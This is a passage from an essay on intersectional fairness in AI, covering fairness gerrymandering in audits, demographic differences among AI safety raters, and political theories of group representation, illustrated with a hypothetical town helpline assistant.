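Having a distinct interest cannot by itself entitle people to extra weight, because everyone is at some intersection. Urban majority-language speakers, for example, are one of the four cells. Crenshaw observes in a footnote that a white man who alleges reverse discrimination is also making a combined claim. He cannot show discrimination by race alone if the employer treats white women well, or by sex alone if it treats Black men well. Yet she found no court that had rejected a white man's claim for combining the two. If combined claims earned extra weight, everyone would get it, including white men, and all the weights would be equal again.

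Priority to the worse off, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, could justify extra weight. Suppose the council can afford either a phone interpreter, which would help 10 rural minority-language speakers, or longer helpline hours, which would help 15 rural majority-language speakers, each by the same amount. If the council weights everyone equally, it should choose the longer hours because they help more people. If the 10 are worse off and the council counts benefits to them more than one and a half times as much, it should choose the interpreter.

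That argument relies on the ten being worse off and on this making benefits to them more important. It would work just as well if all rural residents shared their need. The council might overlook their need because it is distinctive, which is a reason to ask about it. As with weighting by stakes, any extra weight would depend on people's circumstances rather than their cell.

At the end of her article, Crenshaw urges reformers to begin with the needs of the most disadvantaged, which is the closest she comes to a priority principle. She compares discrimination law to a hatch in the ceiling of a crowded basement. People stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom, and usually only those at the top can climb through. One reason she gives for starting at the bottom is that people with a single disadvantage would benefit too. Where that is true, nobody's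 interests need extra weight. A phone interpreter would also help an urban minority-language speaker who is too ill to visit the town hall. But it would not help the 15 people who want longer helpline hours. When the council has to choose between the two groups, it needs a view about priority to justify favouring the smaller one.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Audits of AI systems can leave the same gap as the trial court's ruling. Suppose the council asks every resident whether the town's assistant meets their needs and counts those who are satisfied.

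| | Majority language | Minority language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 25 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 35 of 70 |
| Rural | 15 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Total | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 of 100 |

The assistant satisfies all of the urban minority-language speakers and none of the rural ones. An auditor who checked one attribute at a time would still find equality, because the assistant satisfies exactly half of urban residents, half of rural residents and half of the speakers of each language.

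Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. They imagine a classifier, a program that accepts or rejects people, that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women.

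This result can occur without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), their 2019 follow-up study found that common methods for making classifiers fairer often pass tests on single attributes but fail on combinations. Researchers may not notice, because many test only one attribute at a time. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) found that only seven of 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms reported results on more than one attribute.

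#### How many groups there are to check

Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, distinguish several sets of groups that an auditor might use. With M yes-or-no attributes, there are 2M single-attribute groups, since each attribute divides the population in two. There are 2^M cells, each defined by a yes or no on every attribute, and 3^M groups if a definition can also ignore attributes.

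| Attributes (M) | Single-attribute groups (2M) | Cells (2^M) | All combinations (3^M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

The town has two attributes, so its nine groups are the four defined by one attribute, the four cells defined by both, and the whole population, which is defined by neither.

Yang and colleagues prove that fairness across the cells implies fairness across the broader groups, but not the reverse. The reason is that a broad group's rate is an average of its cells' rates, weighted by their size. For rural residents,

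rural rate = (20/30) × rural majority-language rate + (10/30) × rural minority-language rate.

If every cell's rate is between 45% and 55%, the average must be too. But an average of 50% can also come from rates of 75% and 0%, as it does here. The proof covers any quasi-convex measure of unfairness, which roughly means that a merged group cannot score worse than the worst of the groups in it. An auditor who checks all 3^M groups will also find the problem, since the cells are among them.

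Checking them all soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can always find an unfairly treated group in a reasonable time when groups can be any combination of attributes. They also show that the search is equivalent to a familiar prediction problem, because if the assistant fails one group unusually often, knowing who is in that group helps predict whom it will fail. In the town, guessing from residence alone or language alone is right 50 times out of 100. Guessing that the assistant fails rural minority-language speakers and satisfies everyone else is right 60 times. Ordinary machine learning methods are often good at finding such patterns, so an auditor can use them to look for the group, though they may miss it.

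Kearns and colleagues then use this search to train fairer classifiers. An "auditor" program looks for the worst-treated group, a "learner" program adjusts the classifier in response, and these steps repeat. In a test on data about communities and crime, they roughly equalised false positive rates (how often the classifier labels a negative case positive) across a very large class of groups based on 18 attributes, while keeping some accuracy.

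#### How much a small group's result counts

Their test gives more weight to larger groups. Let α be a group's share of the population, and β the gap between its rate and the overall rate. The system passes if αβ is no more than a chosen limit γ for every group. For the rural minority-language speakers, α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, so αβ is 0.05. For the urban majority-language speakers, α is 0.6 and β is about 0.083, so αβ is also 0.05. A complete failure for ten people thus scores the same as a shortfall of about eight percentage points among sixty, and a γ of 0.05 would allow both.

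The weighting has a statistical purpose, because rates in small groups are noisy. Kearns and colleagues say that an auditor working from a sample has to be able to disregard very small groups. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky object that this gives less weight to underrepresented groups, which they think should arguably be the focus of intersectional fairness. Mirsch and colleagues cite a related argument by Himmelreich and colleagues that leaving such groups out violates the principle of giving priority to the worse off, because these groups often face the gravest injustices. If the council followed Wu and Bodhwani's advice and published the number of people in each subgroup with its results, readers would at least see the 0 of 10.

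Requiring equal rates goes further than reporting them and can leave many other people worse off. Suppose a second assistant satisfies 40% of every cell, or 24, 8, 4 and 4 residents. It passes any test of equality, but it satisfies 40 people where the first satisfied 50. Four rural minority-language speakers gain, while the number of satisfied people in the rest of the town falls by 14. To prefer the second assistant on grounds of priority, the council would have to count each of the four gains as worth at least three and a half of the losses. An assistant that satisfied nobody would also pass. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that a classifier giving everyone the same answer meets all their constraints.

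### Do subgroups multiply without end?

The trial judge in the General Motors case warned of a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Mirsch and colleagues report a version of this objection from Kong, who argues that a researcher who takes intersectionality seriously must either keep dividing groups forever or stop at an arbitrary point.

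Chance is part of the problem. Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of satisfying each person, regardless of group. The chance that it satisfies no one in a given cell of ten people is 1 in 1,024. If an auditor checks only a few cells, a score of zero is strong evidence that something is wrong. But if ten yes-or-no attributes divide a larger population into 1,024 cells of ten people each, an auditor who checks them all should expect about one score of zero by chance alone.

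A developer also cannot promise equal treatment to every conceivable group. The 50 dissatisfied residents are a group too, with a satisfaction rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is "unfair" in this sense to the people it gets wrong. They therefore limit the test to groups that an auditor can define from a set of chosen attributes, without looking at the results.

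Wang argues that endless division into smaller groups is a serious problem only in the abstract, because in practice the context shows which attributes matter. Crenshaw needed only race and sex to make her point. For the town's helpline, residence and language matter more than eye colour because they determine who can use it. The choice of attributes is not arbitrary in easy cases like this one. In harder cases people will disagree about what is relevant, and Wang accepts that expertise is a useful but not definitive guide. A wrong choice can also do harm. Mirsch and colleagues cite a comparison of eleven methods for improving fairness, which found that making a system fairer to one group can make it less fair to groups that nobody had thought to include.

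Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky advise developers to use both knowledge of the subject and experiments to decide how finely to label groups for training, but generally to evaluate the trained algorithm on as many groups as they know of. They trained several algorithms on US census data, using labels of varying detail for the category "Asian Pacific Islander", which includes people as different as Japanese and Hmong Americans. Some algorithms did better with broad labels and others with fine ones, and it was hard to tell in advance which would suit a given algorithm.

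The objection is much stronger against giving weight to cells than against consulting the people in them. Adding a survey question takes a little time, but dividing a cell can shift weight between groups even when nobody's needs have changed. If the town's four cells each have a quarter of the weight and the council splits urban majority-language speakers into old and young, each of the five resulting cells gets a fifth. Urban majority-language speakers then go from 25% of the weight to 40%, and rural minority-language speakers drop from 25% to 20%. If the council kept dividing until each resident had their own cell, weighting cells equally would mean weighting residents equally.

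### Do labels treat members as alike?

Even narrow categories can group together people with different interests. Crenshaw criticises courts for assuming that a discriminator treats everyone of the same race or sex similarly, and one could make the same criticism of a council that assumes all rural minority-language speakers want the same thing. Wang and colleagues describe how categories obscure differences among the people in them, and note that some, such as "other", contain far more variety than the rest. Mirsch and colleagues cite Kong's further criticism that fairness measures reduce social categories to static labels and detach them from the histories of oppression behind them.

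A label can be used to check results even if its members are not alike. The 0 of 10 in the town is a count of individual outcomes, and it would be just as troubling if each of the ten had a different complaint. If the assistant had satisfied five of them, the council could look for what distinguished those five from the others, perhaps age or whether they had a smartphone, and then add that attribute or replace the old one with it.

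Assuming that a group's members are all alike does more damage when the group label determines who speaks or votes. Suppose six of the ten want a phone interpreter and four want translated forms. A representative who reports that "the group" wants an interpreter leaves out the four. A block vote decided by the majority would go further and count the four as supporting something they had not chosen. If the council asks all ten and records each answer separately, it learns about both needs and can see whether the four have more in common with minority-language speakers in town than with their neighbours.

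Mirsch and colleagues make the broader criticism that groups with equal rates can face unequal consequences. They cite Hoffmann's example of a refused loan, which is an inconvenience for a privileged applicant but devastating for someone who faces several kinds of oppression. Similarly, if an assistant fails half of the people in every cell, some may lose a few minutes and others a benefit payment. A table of satisfaction rates would not show this difference, however many cells it had. The council would have to ask people what happened to them when the assistant failed.

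## Whether judgments of AI behaviour differ at the intersections of groups

Researchers can test whether people who belong to two groups judge AI differently than either membership would predict. They ask many people to rate the same outputs, record each rater's gender, age, ethnicity and other attributes, and look for any difference that remains after adding up the effects of each attribute. That remainder corresponds to d in the formula for the time it takes to complete a form. Crenshaw's claim about discrimination suggests that d will sometimes be large, but her evidence was about employers and courts, not opinions of chatbots.

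*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which concerns how language models treat people rather than how people judge models, criticises audits that report a combination of identities whenever it fares worse than each identity alone. Applied to judgments of AI, this test can mistake additive effects for an interaction. Suppose women rate an answer as 5 points more harmful than men do, and rural residents rate it as 5 points more harmful than urban residents do. If the two effects add up, rural women will rate it 10 points higher than urban men, which is more than either attribute accounts for alone, yet the interaction, d, is zero. The same test can miss a real interaction when one attribute raises ratings and the other lowers them.

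### A study of 1,340 chatbot conversations

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) was an early test. It analysed 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The chatbot predates today's assistants, so the results are evidence about raters, not about current systems. The 252 raters lived in the United States and India, and 60 to 104 of them judged each conversation. Each answered 16 to 24 questions on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "unsafe" answer made that rater's overall verdict unsafe.

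In one conversation that Homan and colleagues picked as an illustration, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. With so few raters, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points either way.

Multilevel models offer a partial remedy for small numbers, known as partial pooling. The estimate for each group is a compromise between its own data and the average for everyone:

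estimate = w × group's average + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n / (n + k).

In this formula, n is the number of observations from the group. The constant k is large if individual answers are noisy and small if the true differences between groups are large. In the town, the assistant satisfied none of the ten rural minority-language speakers, 25 of the 60 urban majority-language speakers, and half of all residents. If k is 10, the estimate for the first group moves from 0% to 25%, while the estimate for the second moves from 42% to 43%. The estimate for a small group therefore depends more on the overall rate than the estimate for a large group does. This prevents false alarms, but it also makes a small group that really is unusual look more like everyone else.

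Homan and colleagues applied partial pooling to individual raters and conversations, so that one very strict rater or very provocative conversation would not distort the results. They estimated how race interacts with gender, age and education using ordinary interaction terms rather than partial pooling, with only loose assumptions about how large those interactions would be. The model therefore did little to stabilise the estimates for the smallest demographic intersections.

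The clearest interaction was between race and gender. Race made little difference by itself, but South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to report a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. Women reported more problems than men among White and South Asian raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. A single figure for all women would have averaged these opposite effects.

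The effect of race also depended on how harmful experts judged the conversation to be. The chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for those rated benign to 53% for those rated extreme, while for White raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and the category included people as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no effect or one in the opposite direction. They also report a strong effect of age but contradict themselves about its direction.

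Including the interactions barely improved predictions. It raised the share of variation in ratings explained by the demographic terms and the phase of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%. Once the model also had a separate baseline for each rater and conversation, the versions with and without interactions both explained 60.4%. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that predictive power was roughly the same, and value the interactions mainly for showing how attributes combine.

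### Agreement within groups and across them

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, designed their sample around intersections. For DIVE, their dataset on AI-generated images, they divided people into 30 cells by gender (men and women), generation (Generation Z, millennials, and everyone aged 44 or over, whom they call Generation X) and ethnicity (five groups). They recruited 23 to 25 people for each cell, and 637 remained, about 21 per cell, after they removed careless raters. All lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had studied beyond secondary school.

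The raters judged 1,000 images alongside the prompts that produced them. Of these, 450 raised concerns about bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that earlier reviewers had disagreed about, so the results overstate how often people disagree about AI images in general. Each rater scored about 50 images on two five-point scales, one for how harmful they found the image and one for how harmful they thought other people would find it. To measure agreement, Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each rater's two scores.

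They calculated two kinds of agreement for each group. In-group agreement is how far members agree with one another beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cross-group agreement is the same measure for pairs made up of one member and one outsider. The group association index is the ratio between them:

group association index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement.

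A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and a ratio of 1 means that they agree equally with both.

| Group | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 | No |
| Millennial men | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.06 | No |
| Generation X men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 | No |
| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 | Only before correction |
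| Black women | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 | Only before correction |
| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Generation X Black raters | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 | No |
| Millennial Black raters | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 | Yes |
| Generation Z Black raters | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Generation X East Asian raters | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 | No |

Rastogi and colleagues report ratios from 0.97 to 1.12 for ten single groups and from 0.83 to 1.38 for 31 combinations of two attributes. Twelve of these 41 ratios were significant at the usual 5% threshold, compared with about two expected by chance alone. After a correction for the number of tests, only the ratios for Black raters, millennial Black raters and Generation Z Black raters remained significant. No combination of gender and age was significant even before the correction, so the ratios for millennial men and Generation X men are compatible with no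 difference.

The results for Black raters are the best evidence in DIVE that an overlap can matter. The ratio is 1.04 for Generation Z raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.38 for Generation Z Black raters. However, Rastogi and colleagues report no test of whether 1.38 differs from 1.12. Ratios for combinations of age and ethnicity should also vary more by chance than those for combinations of gender and age, because they come from about 42 raters each, compared with about 106.

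Similar ratios can also have different causes. White women and Black women have nearly the same ratio, but White women agree more, both with each other and with outsiders. Low agreement with outsiders is the bigger problem for a developer, because it means other people's ratings are a poor substitute for a missing group's. In-group agreement is also low in every group. It is only 0.33 even for Generation Z Black raters, so a developer that recruited one of them could not assume the others share that rater's views.

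Rastogi and colleagues also tested how often a different panel would reach a different verdict, which the ratio does not show. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else and compared their average scores. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 images for bias that the other panels passed, or 5% or 6% of the images in the bias category. Men and women differed less, and women also flagged most of the images that men flagged.

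Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, analysed the same data by ethnicity, age and gender together. They tested how reliably each group gave higher scores to more serious violations. Measured against the verdicts of trained safety raters, the scores of Latinx and East Asian groups tracked seriousness least closely. Measured against the judgment of the rest of the crowd, the scores of Black groups did. In both cases the pattern followed ethnicity across ages and genders, which suggests that ethnicity mattered more here than three-way combinations did.

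It also shows a danger in weighting raters by their apparent reliability. A developer that gave more weight to raters who agreed with the crowd would reduce the influence of Black raters because they disagreed with it. Mishra and colleagues say that nobody should use their measures to exclude groups.

### Training models on one group's ratings

Differences among raters matter to users only if they still appear in the model's behaviour after training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI-26) tested this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

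The paper reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The extended version (2025) shows that this figure is an odds ratio of 0.82, calculated after reducing the five-point scale to three levels. This means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, not that their scores were 18% lower. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

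Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better-rated of two answers without first building a reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

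These results show that the choice of raters changes a model, but they don't show that one group's ratings are better. A model counts as "more emotionally aware" here if GPT-4o-mini scored it higher. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scoring against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. If Black participants' idea of emotional awareness differed from GPT-4o-mini's, a model that learned theirs could score lower as a result.

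How disagreement among raters was handled had a larger effect than the raters' gender. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority's rating for each answer reduced it by 15.8 and keeping only unanimous ratings reduced it by 3.9. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping them all, even though averaging also leaves only one rating per answer. Having more training examples could therefore explain only part of the advantage of keeping every rating over majority voting. Majority voting seems to discard useful information about how strongly the minority objects.

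Ali and colleagues did not test intersections. Their statistical model adds up the effects of each attribute, and their training experiments vary one attribute at a time, so the "female" models were trained on data from Black and White women together. Testing intersections would have been hard with this sample. Its 138 Black participants gave five toxicity ratings each, and dividing them by gender and then by politics would have left very little training data.

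### How well group labels predict individuals

A real difference between groups can reveal very little about any one member. In DIVE, a Black rater has a 57% chance of finding an image more harmful than a White rater does, and a woman has a 55% chance of finding it more harmful than a man does, compared with the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared group labels with other information about raters. They trained a language model to predict how unfamiliar raters would answer, giving it either nothing about the person, all of their recorded demographics, some of their earlier ratings, or a "value profile". This is a short description of the person's values that another language model writes after reading those earlier ratings. Let L be the average of −log p, where p is the probability that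 the model assigned to the answer the rater actually gave. The usable information in a description is then

L with no description − L with the description.

In the datasets that recorded demographics, giving the model all the demographic information at once usually brought a small, statistically insignificant gain. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Value profiles retained over 70% of the usable information in the earlier ratings in all four large datasets. They beat demographics everywhere except in the political survey.

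One of these datasets appears to contain 990 of the conversations that Homan and colleagues studied. Sorensen and colleagues sorted its raters into two clusters by their values and found that knowing a rater's cluster preserved 60% of the usable information. Eight clusters did about as well as an individual profile for each person. The clusters did not match the usual demographic categories, and they were more predictive than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

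This is consistent with the large racial gap over the lynching remark, because Sorensen and colleagues measured average predictive power over all conversations, and a gap in a few of them hardly moves the average. If 20 conversations in 1,000 divide Black and White raters sharply, ignoring race will reduce overall accuracy only slightly, even though the predictions for those 20 will be badly wrong for one of the groups. Demographics are also more practical for recruitment, since a developer can ask about someone's age or ethnicity before they have rated anything, whereas Sorensen and colleagues' profiles require earlier ratings. Using demographics and profiles together generally gave the best predictions.

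Other attempts to add demographics to predictive models have had mixed results. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) proposes a model built around demographic groups, but also describes an earlier model that outperformed text-only models even though demographics did not improve its performance.

Giving a language model more of a rater's attributes does not always help it imitate that rater, which may suggest that combinations of attributes are not very informative. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five small open models. Each model predicted how a person with those attributes would rate a text for qualities such as toxicity or politeness, and the study compared its prediction with the real rater's answer. Agreement was usually highest with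 one to three attributes and fell when the prompt listed all of them. For toxicity, the best result came from Mistral, whose agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included a rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. For politeness, four of the five models did best when the prompt included no demographics.

The comparison somewhat favours short descriptions. Eight attributes yield 92 possible descriptions of one, two or three attributes but only one of all eight, so the best short description had many more chances to do well by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the full list did significantly worse for most models on toxicity. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the attributes that most influenced human ratings were not reliably the ones that helped the models. A model's failure to imitate a group is therefore weak evidence that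 the group has no distinctive views.

When Rastogi and colleagues used a small Gemma model to score the DIVE images, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23 if the prompt named a demographic cell. But in their published example prompts, only the versions with demographics explain that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe. The improvement may therefore have come from this explanation rather than from the demographic information.

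Group averages can also conflict for someone with several identities. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for finding the rules that raters seem to follow, such as whether a model should refuse a risky request or gently redirect the user. Some rules were distinctive of one demographic group and tended to apply where that group's ratings differed from others'. But the paper warns that findings for one identity may contradict those for another, and that neither can establish what an individual will value. For example, the average views of rural residents and minority-language speakers could be opposite, and the only way to learn what a rural minority-language speaker thinks would be to ask that person.

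### Sampling a group and weighting it

These studies are most useful for deciding whom to recruit. In DIVE, a developer with a limited budget would have learned more from quotas combining ethnicity with age than from quotas combining gender with age. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from a broad range of backgrounds and recording their demographics. If money is short, they recommend having each rater judge fewer conversations so that more people can judge each one. None of the studies compares rural and urban residents, so the town council would need its own pilot survey to check whether its four cells were the right ones.

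Recruiting extra people from a small group gives that group more weight in the results unless someone corrects for it afterwards. DIVE has about as many East Asian raters as White ones, although their shares of the American and British populations are very different. When Rastogi and colleagues used these raters to check automated safety filters, their benchmark was the most common score among all raters, so each cell had roughly equal influence, whatever its size in the population. That is a sensible way to look for blind spots, but a developer who trained a model on the same scores would also be giving cells equal weight, perhaps without noticing.

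How groups are weighted can reverse the verdict on an answer. Suppose 70% of one group and 36% of another call an answer unsafe, as Black and White raters did in the lynching example, and that the first group makes up 10% of the population and the second makes up the rest. If every person counts equally, the weighted share calling the answer unsafe is 39%, and it passes. If the two groups count equally, the share is 53%, and it fails. Both calculations use the same ratings, so collecting more ratings would not settle which calculation to follow.

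A developer also cannot derive weights directly from the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters in DIVE gave an average of 1.20 for harm to themselves, and White raters gave 0.77. The higher score might mean that the images hurt Black raters more, that they recognised something others missed, or that they used the scale differently. Only the first would give them a larger stake in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's sense. Even then, the ratio of the two averages would not measure how much larger, because a stake depends on the options being compared.

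## Whether communities should be represented as well as individuals

Studies of human raters use groups as labels for sorting individual answers, but communities often also want to speak as communities. Suppose the town council asks all 100 residents whether the assistant should learn the local dialect of the minority language. Of the 20 minority-language speakers, 12 say yes and eight say no. Their language association, following its majority, then writes to the council in favour of the dialect on behalf of all 20. If the council adds the letter to the survey, it will record 32 minority-language speakers for the dialect and eight against, because it will have counted the 12 supporters twice and the eight opponents once on each side.

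The council might still learn something from the letter that the survey didn't cover, which would improve the decision without giving anybody extra weight. Or the letter might express an interest that the community has but none of its members do, in which case the council has left out a stakeholder.

### Representation as a source of knowledge

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource* (2000), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young defends group representation mainly because of the knowledge groups contribute. She focuses on structural groups, whose members have similar opportunities and obstacles because they occupy similar positions in society. She compares these obstacles to the wires of a birdcage, an image borrowed from Marilyn Frye. Looking at one wire doesn't explain why the bird can't escape; one has to see how the wires connect. People in different positions learn different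 things about how a society works. When they share what they know, the public can correct the partial view of whichever group usually defines the problem and better predict what a policy will do.

In earlier work Young proposed three measures for oppressed groups: public resources to organise themselves, a requirement that decision-makers show they had considered the groups' proposals, and a veto over policies that directly affect a group. She did not tie representation to a group's size, because strict proportionality might give American Indians no seats at all in a US legislature, while half of all seats might be more than women need to make their perspectives heard. She also wanted representation inside the groups, so that a Black caucus would give women a specific voice and a women's caucus would do the same for Black members. Her later chapter *Representation and Social Perspective*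 (2000) argues more generally that fairness usually requires special measures to bring marginalised groups into decision-making bodies.

Young describes groups as fluid, with no existence apart from their individual members and the relations among them. *Does Inclusion Require Democracy?* objects that this is in tension with a constitution that has places for named groups, because such a constitution must be rigid about who those groups are. Ferguson (2026), in *Justice and the politics of identity*, instead concludes from Young's work that emancipation comes from changing unjust structures and cannot come from including marginalised identities. But a seat need not rest on a shared identity. The town council could invite someone who lives far from the town hall and cannot use the majority-language helpline, because that person knows what happens to people in that position. If the helpline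 became bilingual, the reason for the invitation would no longer apply.

Anne Phillips, a political theorist, argued in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that it matters who representatives are as well as which ideas they hold. The book covered women, Black Americans and Canada's cultural minorities in separate chapters. In a later interview, *The politics of presence revisited* (Phillips and Asenbaum, 2023), she says she would not divide the subject that way now, because theorists are more alert to how forms of disadvantage intersect. She still defends presence, and thinks people exaggerate the danger of treating a group's members as all alike. But she adds that representatives owe something to the people who chose them, so they cannot simply express whichever part of their own identity seems most important that day.

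#### When a shared background helps

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gives a conditional answer. She discusses descriptive representation, in which representatives share experiences or visible characteristics with the people they represent, as when a farmer represents farmers or a woman represents women.

Her argument depends on a distinction between two jobs of a representative body. When it aggregates, it settles conflicts of interest by voting, and each interest should have power in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A right-handed legislator can vote for left-handers' interests perfectly well if left-handers will otherwise vote that legislator out. When the body deliberates, it tries to understand the problem, and each group with something relevant to add needs at least one person who can speak for it. Left-handers should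 take part in discussing the design of surgical instruments, even if there are very few of them.

Mansbridge finds that shared experience helps deliberation most when a history of domination has left a group distrustful, or when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning the issue is too new for parties and voters to have settled positions. She adds two benefits that do not depend on better deliberation. When a group once thought unfit to rule has members in government, other people's beliefs about the group can change, and the group itself can come to see the government as more legitimate.

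Mansbridge's evidence is mixed, which supports a conditional answer. Claudine Gay found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such effect. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had the highest proportion of women legislators of any state, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. But Mansbridge also describes how Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black US senator in 1993, noticed that a minor amendment would renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag, and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat it. Voters could not have asked her about this during her campaign, because nobody knew the issue would arise.

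Mansbridge argues that a group needs more than one representative in deliberation, even though a fact needs stating only once. She says that members of a group often develop ideas together and may need allies before they voice an unpopular view, and that one representative cannot sit on every committee at once. Her most important reason is that members of the same group disagree with each other. She gives the example of a 16-member commission in Illinois, with one Black woman among its members, that debated a law moving the burden of proof about consent in rape cases from the victim to the accused. Given the history of lynching and the racism of many police forces, Black women had reasons for caution about the law that white women did not share, and Mansbridge says it is unclear whether the commission discussed them.

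People's views about how an AI should behave are often uncrystallized in her sense. Someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should imitate their dialect may give a survey answer they would revise after a ten-minute conversation. In *STELA*, Stevie Bergman and colleagues (2024) tried to draw out such views through discussion. They held separate sessions for people from four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to deliberate about language models' outputs and the norms those outputs should follow.

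The participants in such sessions speak from experience, and nobody has authorised them to speak for a community. Their comments can show a developer that a consideration exists, but not how many people share it. Sessions that sort people by one attribute also have the problem Phillips sees in her own chapters. If a developer holds one discussion for women and another for African Americans, a Black woman could attend either, and she might raise different concerns depending on who else was in the room.

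### Minority cultures and equal votes

The philosopher Will Kymlicka makes a case that does not depend on what groups know. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), he argues that a state can disempower a national minority without infringing any member's civil or political rights. It can encourage settlers to move into the minority's territory, redraw the boundaries of the province the minority controls, or choose the language of government. In the town, the 20 minority-language speakers can lose every decision about language by 80 to 20, even though each has a vote and complete freedom of speech.

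*Multiculturalism as Fairness* (Kukathas, 1997) sets out the theory behind this before criticising it. Kymlicka holds that freedom requires meaningful options, which people find in a "societal culture", a set of institutions and practices that covers most of life and usually shares a language. Members of a minority can lose their culture through no choice of their own, because the majority can outvote them and outbid them for resources. He therefore argues that equality requires some protection for minority cultures. A state cannot stay neutral between cultures, since it has to run its schools and offices in some language. The town's assistant likewise has to greet people in some language.

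Kymlicka limits what groups may claim. He argues that national minorities whose homelands a larger state absorbed can claim self-government, while immigrants can claim help to integrate without giving up their traditions. He also argues that liberals should accept "external protections", which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, but reject "internal restrictions", which stop members from questioning the group's own customs. For example, guaranteeing that the assistant will always offer a minority language would be an external protection, while requiring speakers of that language to use only that language would be an internal restriction.

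*Cultural Success*, a chapter by the philosopher Alan Patten, considers the objection that this is unnecessary because ordinary individual freedoms already let people adapt their culture as they wish. That seems right about cooking or worship, which people can keep up among themselves, but less convincing about language. The freedom to speak a language does not help a patient whose hospital uses another, and individual freedoms do not oblige the hospital to change.

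### Groups that change, disagree and follow their leaders

Kukathas thinks Kymlicka's distinction between immigrants and national minorities is too rigid. Refugees and the children of migrants did not choose to migrate, while many members of national minorities could live in the wider society but choose not to. The Chinese of Malaysia count as immigrants but have their own schools, newspapers and businesses. The Ngarrindjeri of South Australia count as a national minority, yet Kukathas reports that white anthropologists understand more of their traditions than they do. If groups deserve protection because they have a societal culture, the Malaysian Chinese have a stronger claim than the Ngarrindjeri.

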